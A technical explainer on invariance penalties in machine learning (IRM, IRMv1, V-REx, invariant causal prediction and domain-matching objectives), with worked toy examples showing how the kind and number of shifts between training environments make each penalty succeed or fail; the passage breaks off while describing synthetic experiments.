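# How the type of shift between environments breaks invariance penalties

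## What an invariance penalty compares across environments

An invariance penalty is a term added to the training objective of a machine-learning model. Researchers use one when their data come from several sources and the model might learn patterns specific to those sources. The penalty grows when a chosen statistic differs between sources, so training favors features for which the statistic stays the same. Different penalties compare different statistics, and the choice of statistic determines which differences between sources the method can handle.

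In the standard example, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), a program sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand. In one country 80% of the cow pictures have a green background, and in another 90% do. Each country is an environment (also called a domain), which is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X, here the photographs, and labels Y. The animal's shape is a stable feature because its causal relation to the label is the same in both countries. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label may change, as it does here.

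The risk of a predictor in an environment is its expected loss there. Suppose the two animals are equally common and camels appear on sand as often as cows appear on grass. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the rule "green means cow" has a risk of 0.20 in the first country and 0.10 in the second. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default training method for almost all models, pools the data and minimizes the average loss. The background rule is right on 85% of the pooled data, so ERM will favor it if the program can't identify the animals by shape that reliably. The program is then likely to mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Pooling also discards the one clue that could have warned the programmer, which is that the rule was 80% accurate in one country and 90% accurate in the other.

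### Three variables and three regressions

Photographs are awkward to calculate with. Arjovsky and colleagues also give a toy problem small enough to solve by hand:

X₁ = noise of variance s

Y = X₁ + noise of variance s

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, so X₂ is an anticausal feature. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The task is to predict Y by least squares from X₁, X₂ or both, and to still predict it well when s takes some other value or something interferes with X₂.

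| Inputs to the regression | Coefficient | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | on X₁: 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | on X₂: s/(s + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | on X₁: 1/(s + 1) | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both | on X₂: s/(s + 1) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The second row is the covariance of X₂ and Y, which is 2s, divided by the variance of X₂, which is 2s + 1. For the last two rows, X₁ and X₂ can be treated as two readings of Y, with error variances s and 1 respectively. The best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance, so X₁ gets less weight as s grows.

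Only the regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient that does not change with s. It is also the causal predictor, the best predictor that uses only the causes of the label. But its mean squared error in training is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the regression on both inputs gets below 1 in each. ERM therefore relies mostly on X₂. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, it puts weight 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂, as it would if s were 15 in both.

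That predictor does well when s is large, but at s = 0.1 its mean squared error is about 0.88, against 0.1 for the causal predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow an environment in which X₂ is always a million, regardless of Y, and there the pooled predictor is wrong by more than 900,000. Reweighting the two training environments doesn't help, because any mixture of them acts like a single environment with s between 10 and 20, and the weight on X₂ stays above 0.9. Minimizing the worse of the two risks instead of the average fails for the same reason.

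### Equal conditional means: IRM and IRMv1

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. (Arjovsky and colleagues keep the word "classifier" for regression too.) Write Rₑ for the risk in environment e. The problem is then:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimizes Rₑ(v ∘ Φ) over all classifiers v, in every training environment e

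IRM selects features Φ(X) for which the same classifier w is optimal in every environment, and among those it chooses the ones that predict best. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the optimal classifier is a conditional mean. If w can take any form, the constraint therefore requires the mean of Y given Φ(X) = h to be the same in all environments, for every value h that occurs in all of them. The mean of a yes-or-no label determines its whole distribution, so *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) restates IRM for cross-entropy as the requirement that Y be independent of the environment given Φ(X). For a numerical label, the constraint is weaker than independence, because the spread of Y around its mean may still differ between environments.

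Each constraint hides an optimization problem of its own, so nobody trains a neural network on this formula directly. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty for how far w is from being optimal in each environment. The obvious penalty is the distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, and it behaves badly. Take the features X₁ and c·X₂ in the toy problem and let c shrink towards zero. The features approach the right answer, but least squares makes up for the shrinking by inflating the second weight: at s = 10 and c = 0.001 that weight is 909. The penalty explodes just short of the solution and drops to zero at it. Measuring the slope of the risk at w, in place of the distance to the optimum, removes the jump. One loophole remains, because scaling Φ down and w up leaves the predictions alone while it shrinks the penalty. Fixing w closes it, and for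 linear predictors the fixed w can be the single number 1. What is left is IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero when multiplying all the predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not improve them in that environment.

The toy problem shows the mechanism. For a linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ and squared error, the derivative works out as

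2 · [ s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² ]

This derivative is a straight line in s. It can be zero at both s = 10 and s = 20 only if b² = 0, and then a² = a. That leaves the causal predictor (a = 1) and the predictor that always outputs zero (a = 0), and the risk term rules out the second. At the ERM solution, the derivative is about +0.59 in one environment and −0.59 in the other. These cancel, as they must at a minimum of the pooled risk, but their squares add up. λ has to be large, though, because using X₂ cuts the summed risk from 30 to about 1.9. In the sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues give for a version of this problem, the penalty has 100,000 times the weight of the error.

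### Equal risks: V-REx

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare something simpler. Their variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) leaves out the classifier and its optimality and looks only at the risks:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f)) over predictors f

The number of environments is m, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β = 0 this is ERM with equal weight on each environment; as β grows, the equality of the risks matters more than their size. A predictor that relies on the background will do better in the country where the background is more informative, so unequal risks are a sign of that reliance. Training may even raise the risk in the easier environment to bring the two together. Krueger and colleagues consider this worthwhile because if a predictor's risk barely changes between the training environments,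 it should also change little when the same differences become more extreme.

Both penalties work as intended on Colored MNIST, the benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues built for this purpose. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The digit's color agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% at test time. Krueger and colleagues report test accuracies of 17.1% for ERM, 66.9% for IRM, 68.7% for V-REx, and 73.0% for a model given the digits in gray.

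It is unclear how much this proves. On the Colored MNIST task of DomainBed, a benchmark suite, Krueger and colleagues chose all settings without looking at the test environment, and the three methods scored 52.0%, 51.8% and 52.1%. On three sets of natural images, the methods were also within about two points of each other. Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, wrote in November 2026 that the evidence for it over ERM "was limited".

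### Residuals and feature distributions

Testing for invariance is older than either penalty. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses prediction to discover which variables cause Y. Its method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the input variables to see whether a single set of coefficients leaves residuals (the differences between Y and its prediction) that have the same distribution in every environment and are independent of the variables in the subset. The method then reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass.

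This is a much stricter demand than IRM's. It requires the distribution of Y given its causes to be identical across environments, while IRM with squared error requires only the mean to be identical. Peters and colleagues justify it by assuming that whatever distinguishes the environments never acts on Y itself. Arjovsky and colleagues loosen this assumption by letting the noise in Y vary within a finite range, reasoning that noise does not alter the best prediction. In the toy problem, the residuals of the causal predictor have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With enough data, the test therefore rejects X₁, and it also rejects the other three subsets (X₂, both variables, and none).

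Two further objectives come from domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model from labeled data in one domain to unlabeled data in another. They compare features rather than predictions.

One kind of penalty makes P(Φ(X)) equal across environments. For example, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) trains a network to learn features that predict an example's label but do not reveal its domain. Another kind makes P(Φ(X) given Y) equal, so the features of cows have the same distribution in every environment, as do the features of camels, but the proportion of cows may differ.

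The first objective has a well-known weakness when that share differs. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a source environment with 50% positive labels and a target environment with 90%. Equal feature distributions force equal distributions of predictions, so a classifier that is accurate at the source also calls half the target examples positive. They say its target accuracy is at most 20%, but the correct ceiling is 60%, since the classifier can be right about the 50% of examples it calls positive and the 10% that are negative. That is still a poor result on a problem that plain training on the source would have solved.

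Put to the toy problem, the five criteria give these results in the two training environments:

| Quantity compared | Objective | For X₁ | For X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y given the feature | IRM | X₁ in both | 0.952·X₂ and 0.976·X₂ |
| Risk when the feature itself is the prediction | V-REx | 10 and 20 | 1 and 1 |
| Residuals: same distribution, independent of the feature | Invariant causal prediction | variance 10 and 20 | no single slope works in both |
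| P(feature) | Domain-adversarial training | variance 10 and 20 | variance 21 and 41 |
| P(feature given Y) | Conditional matching | variance 5 and 10 | mean Y, variance 1 in both |

Only the first criterion passes the stable feature and fails the spurious one, and two of the others do the reverse. Arjovsky and colleagues designed the problem to favor IRM, so these results should not be read as a ranking. If the noise in Y had the same variance in both environments and only the spread of X₁ changed, X₁ would also pass on risk and on residuals. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, observe that different notions of invariance often contradict one another. They tie the choice among them to the causal structure of the problem.

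### Kinds of shift

Two environments differ in their joint distribution P(X, Y), which factors as either P(X) times P(Y given X) or P(Y) times P(X given Y). The usual names for shifts indicate which factor changes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected contradictory definitions of covariate shift and proposed the definitions that most later work follows. The table also shows whether the mechanism that produces Y has changed, which matters for invariance penalties.

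| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | How to produce it in the toy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Spread X₁ out more and leave both noises alone |
| Label-prior shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Collect extra examples with large Y |
| Concept shift, mechanism of Y intact | P(Y given X) | P(Y given its causes) | Raise the noise in X₂ from 1 to 5 |
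| Change in label noise | Spread of Y given its causes | Mean of Y given its causes | Raise the noise in Y |
| Concept shift, mechanism of Y altered | Mean of Y given its causes | Possibly nothing useful | Make Y equal to 2X₁ plus noise |

Usage of these terms still varies. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use covariate shift only when X causes Y, and label-prior shift only when Y causes X. They also require P(X) to stay constant in a concept shift where X causes Y. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, defines covariate shift and label-prior shift by which conditional distribution stays constant, without mentioning causes. He lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label-prior shift. He also covers a combination of the two, factorizable joint shift, in which the ratio of the new joint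 distribution to the old one is a function of X times a function of Y. Any such shift is equivalent to a label-prior shift followed by a covariate shift.

The rows are not mutually exclusive, because a change in one factorization usually shows up in the other. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with two classes whose inputs cluster around −2 and +2 with equal spread. A label-prior shift that raises the share of the second class from 50% to 70% does not affect P(X given Y), but it changes P(Y given X). An input of 0, halfway between the clusters, now belongs to the second class with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5.

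The toy problem is itself a mixture of shifts. Moving s from 10 to 20 spreads out X₁ and raises the noise in Y, so both P(X) and P(Y given X) change. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such shifts aside as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve", which was surely right for a single training distribution with no further assumptions. Invariance penalties instead use several training environments and assume that something about the stable feature stays the same across them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, explicitly assumes that the spurious correlations vary across the training environments and that the relations that matter for the task do not. Its experiments use training sets constructed to satisfy this assumption.

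Data from hospitals or countries are not constructed this way. The variance of the label noise, the mix of inputs, or the frequency of the labels may differ between them, but IRM and V-REx use the same formulas in every case. So for each kind of shift, we need to ask which quantity stays equal across environments for the stable feature: the conditional mean of the label, the risk, the distribution of the residuals, the distribution of the feature, or its distribution given the label.

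## Environments that are too alike or share no inputs (2019 onward)

An invariance penalty can only act on differences between training environments. Randomly splitting one dataset in half produces two environments with the same distribution, so the ERM solution is optimal in both and has the same risk in each. Apart from sampling noise, the IRM and V-REx penalties are zero, and training returns the ERM solution with all its spurious features.

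Sorting the examples by some variable can make the environments differ more, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also destroy the invariance IRM depends on. Suppose the examples in their three-variable toy problem are split so that those with positive X₂ form one environment and the rest form the other. Among examples with the same X₁, those with positive X₂ tend to have a larger Y, so the mean of Y given X₁ differs between the environments and IRM rejects the causal predictor. The environments therefore have to differ in ways that preserve the stable relation between X₁ and Y.

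### Linear general position

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues give a condition under which the environments differ enough. The input X has d dimensions. It is a linear mixture of stable variables, which determine Y up to a noise term ε, and other variables that may be correlated with ε in any way. The representation Φ is a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r dimensions of the input and discards d − r. The training environments lie in linear general position of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every non-zero vector x,

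dim span { Eₑ[XXᵀ]x − Eₑ[Xε], for all training environments e } > d − r

If x is the error in a predictor's coefficients, the vector for environment e is half the gradient of the risk there. IRM accepts the predictor only if no direction that Φ keeps would lower the risk, so this vector must lie within the d − r dimensions that Φ discards. Under the condition, the vectors from all the environments span too many dimensions to fit there, so every wrong predictor fails this test in at least one environment. A predictor that passes in every training environment is therefore optimal in every other environment that the model allows.

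The condition requires many environments. With 100 input dimensions, it needs more than 199 for r = 1, more than 100 for r = 10 and more than 52 for r = 50. Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic, and they did not find a version for nonlinear models.

The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. The toy problem has d = 2, and the causal predictor has r = 1, so the formula requires more than three environments. No number of environments would satisfy the condition, because when the error is only in the coefficient of X₁, the vectors for all values of s lie on one line. Yet two values of s were enough to single out the causal predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the covariance matrices that violate the condition have measure zero. This result gives limited reassurance, because the toy problem is one of the exceptions and the condition doesn't measure how close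 a set of environments is to violating it.

### At least as many spurious dimensions as environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold for a simple classification model. The label y is +1 or −1, each with the same frequency in every environment. The stable features are Gaussian, with a mean proportional to y and a fixed variance. The dₛ spurious features have the same form, but their means and variance depend on the environment. The program's input is a linear mixture of all these features.

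The IRM solution is the best predictor that uses only the stable features if there are more than dₛ training environments and mild conditions hold. If there are dₛ or fewer environments and the spurious means are linearly independent, a predictor that also uses spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint exactly and have a lower risk.

A small case shows how this happens. Let the two labels be equally common and all the variances be 1. One stable feature has mean y, and a classifier that uses it alone is right 84% of the time. Two spurious features have these means:

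| | First spurious feature | Second spurious feature | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2y | y | 3y |
| Environment 2 | y | 2y | 3y |
| Environment 3 | 2y | 0 | 2y |

Suppose training uses only environments 1 and 2. Each spurious feature changes between them, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. The log-odds of the label given the sum are 3 times the sum in both environments, so the sum satisfies IRM's invariance condition, however flexible the classifier is. Predictions from the sum alone are right 98% of the time, and adding the stable feature raises this to 99%. If the spurious means change sign at test time, predictions from the sum alone are right less than 2% of the time. When environment 3 is added to the training data, the sum no longer satisfies the condition, and neither does any other weighting of the two spurious features.

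In general, the dₛ weights on the spurious features must satisfy one linear equation per environment, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than weights.

In the small case, the sum also has equal risks in environments 1 and 2, so V-REx's variance penalty is zero at any weight. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the same happens with dₛ or fewer environments whenever the spurious variance is the same in all of them. For unequal variances, they choose the weights to keep the error rate, rather than the log-odds, constant. The resulting predictor uses only spurious features and beats the invariant predictor if those features are informative enough. In their simulations, such predictors kept their advantage until the number of environments was roughly the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of stable ones.

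Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained IRM on data from their model, with three stable and six spurious dimensions. The stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM, so it failed badly when they reversed the spurious correlations. With more than six it did much better, but training still often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate. Under the formula of Arjovsky and colleagues, IRM would need more than nine environments here. The six-environment threshold helps explain why two environments were enough on Colored MNIST, where color is the only spurious feature.

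In other models, IRMv1 can fail even with enough environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) analyzes a regression with one stable feature, one spurious feature and two environments. For each environment, the weights at which the IRMv1 derivative is zero form an ellipse. The two ellipses cross at four points: the invariant predictor, the zero predictor and two predictors that use the spurious feature. One of those two has lower training loss than the invariant predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a similar failure on binary features and attributes it to the restricted classifier, not to a shortage of environments.

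### Two environments that barely differ

In the toy problem there are no such extra crossings for any two distinct values of s, so IRMv1 has the right solution. How firmly the penalty holds training to that solution is another matter. With its terms in s collected, the derivative for the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

2(sA + b²), where A = (a + b)² + b² − a − 2b

The penalty is the sum of the squares of this expression at s₁ and s₂. Fix b and choose A to make the sum as small as possible. The best choice is A = −b²(s₁ + s₂)/(s₁² + s₂²), and it leaves

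smallest penalty = 4b⁴(s₁ − s₂)²/(s₁² + s₂²)

This is the least that a predictor can pay for putting weight b on X₂. For s = 10 and 20 it is 0.8b⁴, and for s = 10 and 11 only about 0.018b⁴. A predictor that ignores X₁ altogether (a = 0) attains this minimum with b close to 1. The table compares it with the causal predictor:

| | s = 10 and 20 | s = 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on X₂ when a = 0 | 0.971 | 0.955 |
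| Its summed risk | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| Its summed penalty | 0.711 | 0.0150 |
| Summed risk of the causal predictor | 30 | 21 |
| Penalty weight λ at which the two tie | 39.5 | 1,270 |
| Actual IRMv1 minimum at that λ | a = 0.61, b = 0.58 | a = 0.61, b = 0.57 |
| Weight on X₂ at the minimum for λ = 100,000 | 0.055 | 0.16 |

Below the tie, the predictor that uses only the effect of Y beats the one that uses only its cause. But the tie flatters the penalty, because a mixture of the two features does better than either candidate at that point. Near the causal predictor, a small weight b on X₂ lowers the summed risk by about 2b(s₁ + s₂), while the penalty grows only as b⁴. The balance between them gives

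b³ ≈ (s₁ + s₂)(s₁² + s₂²) / (8λ(s₁ − s₂)²)

Cutting the weight on X₂ tenfold therefore requires raising λ a thousandfold. At λ = 100,000, the ratio used in Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code, the predictor trained on s = 10 and 11 still has a weight of 0.16 on X₂. If X₂ is fixed at a million, the prediction is off by about 160,000.

These figures assume unlimited data. With s = 10 and 11, the derivatives at the a = 0 predictor are about +0.09 and −0.08. With 1,000 examples per environment, the sampling error in each derivative is about 0.3 at that predictor and above 0.6 at the causal predictor. The estimated penalty is therefore likely to be higher for the causal predictor than for the a = 0 predictor, and raising λ gives this error more weight.

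Huh and Baidya point out that a penalty enforces an exact constraint only as its weight goes to infinity, and large weights make training slow and unstable. They use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a multiplier for each constraint, adjusts it during training, and works with penalty weights of around 10. This would help less in the toy problem, because the constraints are flat in the direction of b at the causal predictor, so no finite multiplier can offset the gain from using X₂.

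### Environments with no inputs in common

Environments can also be too different for IRM to work. IRM compares the mean of Y given Φ(X) = h only at values h in the support of Φ(X) in both environments. If the supports do not overlap, there is nothing to compare, so Φ meets the invariance condition regardless of which features it uses.

Suppose the two countries in the cows and camels example have no backgrounds in common. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on grass and 80% of the camels on sand. In the second, 90% of the cows stand on snow and 90% of the camels on gravel. The remaining animals of each species stand on their country's other background. If Φ(X) is the background, a single classifier can give a cow probability of 0.8 on grass, 0.2 on sand, 0.9 on snow and 0.1 on gravel. This classifier is optimal in both countries, so IRM accepts the background. If both countries had grass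 and sand instead, the same percentages would give two different cow probabilities for grass, 0.8 and 0.9, and IRM would reject the background.

If the animal's shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, IRM will select the background over the shape, and the two together over either one alone. IRMv1 has the same problem because the derivative it penalizes is zero in both countries. V-REx would penalize the background for its unequal error rates of 20% and 10%, but not if both rates were 10%.

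A shared background does not help if something else in the picture reveals which country it came from. If each country's photographs carry a different watermark, no combination of watermark and background appears in both countries. The complete photograph then passes the test, and since no representation predicts better, IRM with a flexible model reaches the ERM solution.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest assuming that the invariant classifier is simple, such as linear, so that a relation fitted to one range of inputs must also hold in the other. This restricts the model when Φ is simple too. But if Φ is a neural network, it can compute the log-odds for each background itself, and the fixed classifier w = 1 is then optimal in both countries.

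Statistical tests become unreliable well before the overlap disappears. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) simulated ten variables in five environments with strong shifts and tested whether the relation between Y and its true causes was the same in all of them. It was, so a test at the 5% level should reject the true causes 5% of the time. With linear mechanisms, a test that groups examples by their predicted value rejected them 49% of the time. Another test, which requires an estimate of each environment's probability given the inputs, rejected them every time because the shifts made the environment almost certain from the inputs. Patel's preferred test reduced false rejections to 6–9%, but when he added an effect of Y to the set of true causes, it detected the change in only 28% of cases.

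### How many environments, and how different

The answers in later work range from three environments to more than the number of spurious dimensions, mainly because the assumptions differ.

In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove, for a variant of the earlier Gaussian model, that ERM and IRM both need a number of environments that grows in proportion to dₛ. Their own algorithm, which matches the distributions of features across environments, needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of dₛ. This large reduction depends on stable features whose distribution does not change, and X₁ in the toy problem is not one of them.

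*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that even fewer environments, one base environment and two others, are enough to identify the causal graph of any acyclic model in which the variables determine the noise terms exactly. This doesn't contradict the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the theorem concerns causal variables that the researcher observes directly, whereas in their model IRM must find the stable features inside an unknown mixture.

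Even with only two observed features, two environments can be too few to identify a single invariant set of features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives simulated cases, with 200 examples per environment, in which two sets of features are invariant across the first two environments but only one remains invariant when a third is added.

The type of change between environments matters as much as the number of environments. Patel distinguishes two requirements. The environments must disturb the relation between Y and its effects, or a set containing an effect will pass as invariant. They must also shift the causes of Y, or a set missing a cause will pass. If both hold and the mechanism of Y never changes, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects, direct or indirect. A missing cause is the lesser problem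 for IRM because its risk term favors keeping useful features. It is serious for invariant causal prediction, which reports only the variables common to all the passing sets. When Patel stopped shifting the causes, the score for recovering them with such a rule fell from 0.41 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, put a number on the difference. In their linear Gaussian model, k of the d input dimensions are stable, and each environment sets how strongly the spurious features depend on Y. The quantity γ measures the largest gap between environments in the mean of a spurious feature, given the stable ones. If the environments do not differ in this way, no amount of data identifies the stable features. If they do, and the differences cover every spurious direction about equally well, the number of examples needed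 in each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the data requirement. The toy problem has the same quadratic dependence, since its smallest penalty shrinks with (s₁ − s₂)². Covering every spurious direction again takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions.

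The formula implies that doubling the number of environments halves the number of examples needed from each. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives the same inverse relation from general learning bounds. Adding environments therefore need not increase the total amount of data required, though the formula of Zhou and colleagues implies that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

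The experiments support this most clearly on synthetic data. With 20 features, of which 4 were stable, and 4 environments, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of stable features among the four selected from 20%, the same as random selection, to 100%. The full condition requires 17 environments, so structure in the data can make up for a shortage of them.

The benchmark results are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 54% for ERM and 61% for IRM at γ = 0, and 76% and 84% at γ = 0.8. IRM's lead is almost the same in both settings. But at γ = 0 the environments contain no information that an invariance penalty could use, so at least that lead must have another source. On two photo datasets, one of faces and one of birds, the "high diversity" setting removes the spurious bias shared by the environments, which makes the task easier for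 any method. In that setting, IRM's lead over ERM shrank from six points to one on the faces and from six to two on the birds.

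## Label noise that differs between environments (2020 onward)

Suppose several hospitals want to predict how ill a patient will become (Y) from the dose of a toxin (X₁) and from a blood marker that rises with the illness (X₂). On average, the dose has the same effect everywhere. In one hospital the patients are alike in age and health, so the dose nearly determines how ill they get. In another, age and health vary more, and the same dose makes some patients much sicker than others. The label noise, which is the part of Y that its causes don't explain, therefore has a larger variance in the second hospital. Even a perfect model of the dose's effect has a higher risk there, and V-REx penalizes the model for that difference.

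### The predictor that equal risk selects

The three-variable problem of Arjovsky and colleagues has the same structure. Write v₁ for the variance of X₁, v_Y for the variance of the label noise and v₂ for the variance of the noise in X₂. The predictor aX₁ + bX₂ then misses Y by

(a + b − 1) · X₁ + (b − 1) · (noise in Y) + b · (noise in X₂)

These three parts are independent, so their variances add up to the risk:

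R = (a + b − 1)²v₁ + (b − 1)²v_Y + b²v₂

If two environments differ in only one of the variances, their risks are equal only when that variance's coefficient is zero. In an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues use this to show that the predictor V-REx finds depends on which variance changes. If only v₂ changes, b must be 0, and the lowest risk is then at a = 1, which is the causal predictor. If only v_Y changes, b must be 1, and the lowest risk is then at a = 0, which is the anticausal predictor that relies entirely on the effect of Y.

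In the original problem v₁ and v_Y both equal s, and v₂ is 1. The risk becomes

R = s[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b²

The risks at s = 10 and s = 20 are equal only if the bracket is zero, which again gives a = 0 and b = 1. That predictor has a risk of 1 in both environments, while the causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20. The anticausal predictor therefore does better on both terms of the V-REx objective, with a lower average risk and a lower variance between the risks.

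Using the penalty is worse than using no penalty. ERM gives X₁ a weight of 0.063. V-REx lowers that weight to 0.047 at β = 100 and 0.015 at β = 10,000, and it goes to zero as β grows. At s = 0.1, the anticausal predictor has a mean squared error of 1, compared with 0.88 for ERM.

This does not contradict the theory behind V-REx, because Krueger and colleagues assume that the mechanism of Y, including its noise, never changes. Under this assumption, they prove that a linear model with equal risk in every environment must have the causal weights, provided that each input variable is set to three different values in three of the environments. With any other weights, the risk is a quadratic function of the value that some variable is set to, and a quadratic cannot take the same value at three points. They consider it "not overly restrictive" to forbid changes to Y, but this is a strong assumption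 for hospitals with different patients.

### Why comparing means avoids the problem

Arjovsky and colleagues let the label noise vary because it does not change the best prediction, and the same reasoning carries over to IRMv1. The causal predictor has a risk of v_Y, which is a constant as far as its weights are concerned, so it disappears when we take the derivative. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂, half of the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes is

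(a + b)(a + b − 1)v₁ + b(b − 1)v_Y + b²v₂

At a = 1 and b = 0, this is zero for any values of the three variances. In the original problem, where v₁ and v_Y change together, the only other predictor that passes in both environments is the one that always outputs zero.

IRM is less safe when only v_Y changes. The middle term must then be zero, which allows b = 1 as well as b = 0. With b = 1, the rest of the expression is zero if a² + a + v₂/v₁ = 0, which has real solutions whenever v₁ is at least 4v₂. For v₁ = 10 and v₂ = 1, one solution is the predictor X₂ − 0.113X₁. Its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions at every level of label noise, so it meets IRM's condition exactly, and its risk is only 1.13. IRM will select it over the causal predictor, whose risks are 10 and 20 when v_Y is 10 and 20. Adding more environments that differ only in v_Y does not rule this predictor out.

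IRM's advantage is also limited to numerical labels. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of the animals in one country and 20% in the other. A cow-shaped animal is then labeled "cow" 95% of the time in the first country and 80% in the second. The noise changes the mean of the label given the shape, so IRM rejects the shape, as V-REx does.

### Which variances change

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, extend the derivation to every combination of changing variances. Their own method treats environments as random draws and minimizes a high quantile of the risk, so that the predictor does well in, say, 95% of environments. As the quantile approaches 100%, the method seeks equal risks and has the same weakness as V-REx. The analysis also belongs to the material that Eastwood's co-author Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially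 Robust Deep Learning*, turned into a thesis chapter. The table gives the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk in each case, with a correction to the first row:

| What changes | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | v₂/(v_Y + v₂) | v_Y/(v_Y + v₂) | v_Y·v₂/(v_Y + v₂) |
| v₂ | 1 | 0 | v_Y |
| v₁ and v₂ | 1 | 0 | v_Y |
| v_Y | 0 | 1 | v₂ |
| v₁ and v_Y | 0 | 1 | v₂ |
| v₂ and v_Y | no solution | no solution | – |
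| All three | no solution | no solution | – |

When only v₁ changes between environments, equal risk requires only that the weights on X₁ and X₂ add up to 1. Because both inputs are noisy readings of Y, the best mixture of them has lower risk than either alone. If v_Y and v₂ are both 1, equal weights give a risk of ½, while X₁ or X₂ alone gives 1. Eastwood and colleagues instead give the causal predictor if v_Y is smaller than v₂, the anticausal one if it is larger, and any mixture if the two are equal. The best mixture is also the ordinary regression on both inputs, whose coefficients do not depend on v₁. V-REx, IRM and ERM all arrive at it, so X₂ cannot be identified as spurious from environments that differ only in the spread of X₁.

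The rows with several changing variances hold if the variances all rise together, or if there are enough environments to separate their effects. Suppose v_Y rises from 10 to 20 and v₂ from 1 to 5. The risks in the two environments then differ by at least 2.9, and the gap is smallest at weights of 0.29 on X₁ and 0.71 on X₂. V-REx approaches these weights as β grows. If v₂ instead falls from 5 to 1 while v_Y rises, weights of 0.39 and 0.61 give a risk of 3.4 in both environments. So with only two environments, an equal-risk solution can exist by coincidence, and it still relies mostly on X₂.

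### The experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic problems that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed for IRM. X₁ and X₂ have ten dimensions each, and the weights that connect them to Y are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. The three training environments have 1,000 samples each and a noise parameter e of 0.2, 2 and 5. In half of the problems, the label noise has variance e² and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. In the other half, the variances are swapped. Some versions add a hidden variable that affects X₁, Y and X₂, and some scramble the inputs so that the model receives rotated mixtures of X₁ and X₂.

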